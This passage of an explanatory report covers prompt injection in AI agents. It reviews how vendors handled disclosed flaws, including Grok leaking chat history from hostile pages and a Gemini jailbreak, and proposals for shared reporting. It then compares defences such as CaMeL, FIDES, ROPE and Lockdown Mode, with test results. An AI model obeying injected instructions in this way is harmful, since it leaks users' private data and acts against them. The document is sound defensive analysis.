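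The Next Web suggests that companies hesitate to publish advisories because prompt injection results from how a model behaves and the available fixes are only partial. An advisory normally tells customers which version is safe, but a developer may not be able to promise that any version is. The developer could still announce which attack it had blocked and advise customers to limit the agent's access.

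The companies sometimes do record flaws publicly. The Next Web mentions three CVE entries for another Anthropic tool. In August 2026 the security company Novee presented further flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. Google gave its flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and changed how its tool determines what to trust when it runs unattended. OpenAI strengthened its code repository and warned in its documentation that one kind of workflow file could contain untrusted text.

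Anthropic handled these cases differently, which suggests that it had no fixed practice for injection flaws. Both involved an agent on GitHub that could leak secret keys after reading a stranger's text. Novee's attack also let an outsider run code on Anthropic's own systems, which may have made it look more like a conventional vulnerability. But SecurityWeek reports that Guan's attack could run commands too, so the difference was small.

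### Publishing before there is a fix

Coordinated disclosure works only if the developer responds. If the developer doesn't, the researcher can either leave users unaware of the danger or publish a flaw that criminals might use. Brown and Jaycox describe Google's policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers who want a reward must give Google time to fix a flaw, but Google doesn't try to control what they publish afterwards. Researchers whose findings are ineligible for a reward therefore have little reason to wait.

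Every day in August 2025, Rehberger published a disclosure about an AI product, in a series he called the Month of AI Bugs. Many concerned coding agents. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison lists disclosures about Google's agent Jules on three consecutive days. They included a data leak through images, like the one Rehberger had reported in ChatGPT more than two years earlier.

Rehberger's daily series showed similar mistakes in many products, whereas a single advisory can make a flaw look like one company's mistake. Daily publication also made it harder for companies to dismiss the problem as rare, but it didn't ensure that they fixed it. Three months later, Google released Antigravity with weaknesses that Rehberger had already described in Windsurf.

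Researchers at the security company Adversa AI found that when a user asked Grok, xAI's assistant, to summarise a hostile web page, Grok could send the attacker the user's name, location, subscription plan and chat history. The user didn't have to click anything and received no warning.

Adversa reported the Grok leak to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but sent no further response, according to Paganini (2026), in *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft*. Adversa could still reproduce the leak on 19 August, eleven weeks later, and published its findings that month. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) wrote on 25 August that the researchers had withheld full details because xAI had not taken action. It is unclear whether xAI has since fixed the leak.

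Rehberger had a similar experience with xAI in 2024. Willison records in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* that Rehberger answered the company's questions about several Grok flaws for weeks, but it closed all his reports as "Informational". Rehberger then published the flaws to warn users. Both accounts come from researchers, and xAI may have had reasons it didn't share. Even so, eleven weeks is a long time to leave people's chat histories exposed without telling the researchers whether a fix is coming.

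Adversa also used a related technique to make Gemini produce content it would normally refuse. Adversa didn't formally report this to Google because Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks, though Google accepts unpaid reports of them through its product feedback buttons. Adversa found that the technique had become much less successful against Gemini since June, but Malwarebytes reports that Google had not fully fixed the problem.

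### Proposals for a shared system

In March 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a system for reporting AI flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The team included specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy. They argued that AI companies were far behind the software industry in handling outside reports, and recommended three changes:

- Researchers should use a standard report form and follow agreed rules for testing, so that companies can reproduce and sort flaws more easily.
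- Companies should accept reports about a wide range of flaws and offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules.
- Shared infrastructure should pass each report to every organisation that the flaw may affect, because an attack on one model often works on others.

Google and OpenAI have addressed parts of the first proposal separately. Google's feedback feature collects technical details similar to those a standard form would request, but only for Google. OpenAI applies its 50% threshold and asks for suggested fixes. A researcher who finds the same weakness in both companies' products must still prepare two different reports.

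OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty partly meets the second proposal. Its security and safety teams can pass reports to each other, so OpenAI can still consider a finding that isn't a conventional security flaw. Rehberger's report about false memories might have been better received under these rules. But OpenAI and Google still exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes, and OpenAI considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case. On legal protection, Brown and Jaycox had already pointed out in 2024 that Google's rules on prohibited uses of its AI make exceptions for educational and scientific work. These exceptions offer narrower protection than a promise not to sue.

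The third proposal has made the least visible progress. Guan's team reported one pattern of attack to three companies and received a different payment and response from each. The Next Web wrote in 2026 that there was still no established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. Some companies are assigning more people to the problem. For example, SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure and security community.

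With a shared system, users of all three coding tools could have learned of Guan's findings at the same time and checked a single record for fixes. It would have made less difference to Antigravity, because Rehberger had already published his Windsurf findings in August 2025 and Google could have read them before it released a product based on the same code.

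## Limiting what a deceived assistant can do, 2025 to 2026

Fixing reported flaws protects users only from attacks that somebody has already found. Training and filters stop many others, but adaptive attackers have got past most of these defences. Some researchers and developers therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and use ordinary software around it to limit the damage.

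The principle behind this approach, as stated in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences. David C recommends a simple version that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't open the user's files.

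Such a rule works the same way however the attacker words the text. But it can also block legitimate work, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads.

### One request through CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant into two models. A planning model can use tools but never sees outside text, and a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools.

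Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL would handle a user's harmless request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model sees only the user's words. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
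2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planning model.
4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against the user's policy. It sends the message if the address is one the user trusts, and otherwise asks for approval.

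If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may treat it as genuine but has no tool for forwarding mail. The planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the email, and the program doesn't include a forwarding step.

An attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL's designers pointed out that Willison's original design had no protection against this. To counter it, their interpreter records where each value came from. The record can also include who may read a piece of data, so that a policy can stop a private document from going to an outsider.

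The division could also improve privacy. Finding an address is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model could run on the user's own computer. The company providing the planning model would then never see the email.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo test. Other teams have since confirmed that it resists the test's attacks, but it left many tasks unfinished in their runs. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands tested it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, includes a run on all 97 tasks.

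| Test of CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2, checks off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, checks off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| All tasks, *SecureClaw*'s adapted version | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |

The attack figures for banking cover only the runs that finished. The teams behind all these tests had their own designs to promote, and the *SecureClaw* team had to adapt CaMeL's code to fit the test, which may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks. Still, two teams independently found a large drop in the number of tasks completed.

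Some of the apparent security came from agents that stopped before completing either the attack or the user's task. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes runs in which CaMeL retrieved the right bill or email but never wrote the answer or took the final step.

In the banking tests, the policy checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped only a few attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They stopped so few partly because, in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack required an action that the user's task would never need, so separating the two models was usually enough to stop it. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed. The checks would matter more against an attacker who could guess the plan, since that attacker might choose an attack that fits it.

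Some of the lost tasks are unavoidable. If a user asks an agent to follow the payment instructions on a bill, the payment details have to come from the bill, and a strict policy will reject them. Garby and colleagues report a similar loss for TypeGuard, another system that tracks data. It completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

### What CaMeL does not protect

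CaMeL controls which actions an agent takes and where data goes, but it can't ensure that the content is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email the day's schedule to the boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change what the boss reads. A false warning in an email summary could reach the user the same way.

CaMeL also cannot help a user who has told the agent to follow a document that an attacker has altered. Its designers consider this case out of scope. The system that Garby and colleagues built also failed in this case, and they regard the problem as a limit of tracking data in general.

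Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this, as well as the risk that users will tire of approval requests. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he struggles with such policies himself. He hopes for a version of CaMeL with well-chosen defaults.

Mistakes in tracking can let data escape. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that splitting the models isn't enough, because the quarantined model can copy private notes into a reply that was already part of the plan. Labels on the notes stop this, but a program can also reveal a secret through which steps it runs, so the labels have to cover that too. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to do this, but Garby and colleagues found that its tracking could still miss information revealed by a step the program skipped.

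Problems also arise when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents treated the hostile text in the applicant database as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

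The researchers propose sending instructions and outside data between agents separately. In their test of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and 0.0% with the new method. The failure was rare in this test, but it shows that combining secure agents doesn't necessarily make a secure system. The researchers ran CaMeL without data policies, which might have blocked the outside email.

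CaMeL is also harder to use with agents that operate a computer through the screen, because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance. Its programs contained about 40 branches on average, versus about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

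Hostile text couldn't add a step to these plans, but false information on the screen could make the agent take the wrong branch. Policies are little help here because the same click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that also tracks data but lets the agent plan one step at a time. Its software labels each piece of data according to whether an outsider could have written it and who may see it. The software puts untrusted text in a sealed variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. If the model opens the variable, the software treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks actions that require trusted input, such as payments.

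Suppose a user asks FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model's next step depends on whether the emails contain a request. A quarantined model can read them and output only yes or no. An attacker might cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another sealed variable, which goes straight to the calendar.

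Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, although they left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers because few of the tasks needed it. The table gives the share of harmless tasks completed:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
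| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without policies, and none against either the ordinary agent or FIDES with policies on. With policies on, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent in every group except travel. OpenAI's o1 reasoning model used the sealed variables better and raised FIDES' travel result to 68%.

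The count of zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring recorded as successful against FIDES. The researchers excluded them after checking them by hand. One of their grounds for excluding an attack was that it only changed text, but changed text can still mislead a reader. The researchers also labelled data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company deploying FIDES would have no list of the data attackers will use, so it would have to judge for itself what an outsider might control.

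### Building narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They propose building agents for particular jobs and describe six patterns for limiting them:

| Pattern | Restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A shop's chatbot sends the customer a link to their last order |
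| Plan then execute | The model chooses its actions before reading outside text | An assistant emails today's schedule to the boss |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | Each model says whether one file is an invoice |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only by reference | An assistant passes on an address it hasn't seen |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first | CaMeL |
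| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words once they have served their purpose | A car dealer's chatbot turns a request into a search, then forgets the wording |

The researchers apply these patterns to ten kinds of product. The shop's chatbot loses little usefulness under the strictest pattern, because its job is to direct people to the right page. An email assistant needs a looser pattern, which leaves more for an attacker to influence. Even under the map-reduce pattern, an attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice.

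Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities:

- processing untrustworthy input
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- changing something or communicating with the outside.

The rule adapts Willison's three conditions for data theft. It also covers harms such as an unwanted purchase or resignation letter, because it includes any change the agent can make.

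Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or require approval before it writes to anyone new. An agent's abilities may also change during a session. For example, it could do research on the web and then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

Meta says that an agent that needs all three abilities should not act without supervision. Most useful personal agents need all three, including Meta's own Muse. Meta concedes that a user may approve a request without checking it, and that approval is poorly suited to background tasks. It is therefore researching agents that supervise other agents, though an attacker might deceive those too.

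### Newer designs that complete more tasks

Several designs from 2026 let an agent use outside information when the user has asked for it. Garby and colleagues built a banking agent called Randori, whose planning model can mark a particular source as trusted, such as a bill the user wants to pay, before it reads anything. Randori also tests each plan on made-up data first, so that a real error message can't influence its corrections. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on.

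Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both successful attacks, the user told the agent to make a payment according to a file that the attacker had replaced. The researchers also produced computer-checked proofs that Randori's tracking has no gaps of the kind they found in CaMeL, but these proofs don't cover a user's decision to trust the wrong file.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the details that can do the most harm, such as the account receiving a payment. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice, ROPE sets which sources may supply each sensitive detail before the agent reads any outside text. When the agent tries to pay, ordinary software checks that the account number appears in one of those sources, such as an email that the mail system has verified as Alice's. An email from a stranger who signs as Alice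 would fail this check, but one from a thief using her account would presumably pass.

The agent can otherwise choose its own steps, so ROPE interferes less with ordinary work. On the AgentDyn test, with the small model GPT-4o-mini, ROPE cut successful attacks from 49.6% to 0.3%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%. Three other defences completed between 6.7% and 18.3% of tasks. ROPE checks only actions, so it doesn't protect a user from a misleading answer.

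*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reruns the model with possible instructions removed from the outside text and checks whether it still proposes the same action. If the action changes, the system cleans the text and continues the task. In tests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 76.1% of tasks under attack. These results cover only the attacks tested, whereas CaMeL and ROPE can rule out certain actions whatever the attacker writes. MELON, an earlier defence that reran the model, also did well until attackers adapted to it.

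### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies fixed limits in a product people already use. OpenAI introduced it for organisations on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. It is optional, and OpenAI recommends it for people at higher risk, such as executives and security staff, or for work with sensitive information.

The mode turns off or limits:

- live web access and images in answers
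- Deep Research, including shopping research, and Agent Mode
- live connections to other services
- file downloads and network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.

ChatGPT can still browse in this mode, but it reads stored copies of pages from OpenAI's own network. A request for a live page can carry data to an attacker's server, as in the ChatGPT image leak, but reading a stored copy sends the attacker nothing. This mode is stricter than OpenAI's usual check, which allows live requests to addresses that are already public.

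Hostile instructions in a stored page could still lead to a false summary. The stored page may also be out of date, which is a serious drawback for someone checking a price or following the news. A user who wants ChatGPT to book a trip or research a subject in depth has to leave the mode and lose its protection.

The protection also depends on OpenAI finding every outbound channel. The leak through page previews in November 2026 happened because one channel was still open. An organisation's administrators can choose which apps and actions stay available, so data could still leave through an app that sends email if they allow that app.

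On the same day in February, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features of ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. The label marks features with risks that the industry's protections don't yet fully address. A programmer who gives Codex internet access, for example, sees the label beside the setting, with an explanation of what will change. OpenAI says it will remove a label once protections are good enough for general use.

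The labels warn users but don't block anything. They appear when someone is choosing a setting, which is probably a better time to consider the risk than halfway through a task. They also commit OpenAI to saying publicly which features it still considers risky.

Other evidence of adoption is less specific. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) told companies that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and that they must keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Google already limits how its Workspace assistant combines tools, and Microsoft has published a tutorial for FIDES. These steps share some ideas with CaMeL and ROPE, but the detailed tracking in those two is much better documented in research than in consumer products.

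### Will better models make the risk tolerable?

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so developers should plan for it as a permanent risk. He asked them to imagine giving an attacker direct access to every tool the model can use. If the risk is still too high after they have limited those tools, the system may be a bad use for a language model. He also recommended recording failed actions, since an attacker will probably need several attempts, and distrusting any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection.

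He bases his warning on the history of SQL injection. Programmers had known about it since the 1990s, but the attacks peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into many websites without protecting them. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies add language models to most of their software in the same way.

The strongest reply is that the risk doesn't have to be zero, since employers already give access to money and email to people who could be deceived by a clever fraudster. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

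Recent test results support this optimism. According to VentureBeat, individual attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded 50.7% of the time with Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% with the later Opus 4.8 when no safeguards were added. Adding safeguards reduced the Opus 4.8 rate to 0.5%. Two months later, after Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that prompt injection might no longer be a problem for browser agents.

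In June, discussing an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, Willison (2026) agreed that training appeared to be making attacks much harder, though he had long been sceptical of such claims. He still advised against using an agent wherever an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

Even if those attempts were a random sample of independent attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of 0.05%, or about 500 successes in a million attempts. The comparison with an employee is also weaker at this scale, because a trick that fools one copy of an assistant may fool many others.

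David C and the optimists agree on more than this dispute suggests. He supports techniques that make models harder to deceive, and OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode alongside its training. Strict designs also reduce performance less when the model is better, as FIDES' results with o1 show, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the strongest models failed relatively few additional tasks under their restrictions. The two sides still disagree over whether an agent that is rarely fooled should be free to take actions its user can't undo. A low failure rate may be acceptable for drafting a reply but is much harder to accept for a bank transfer.
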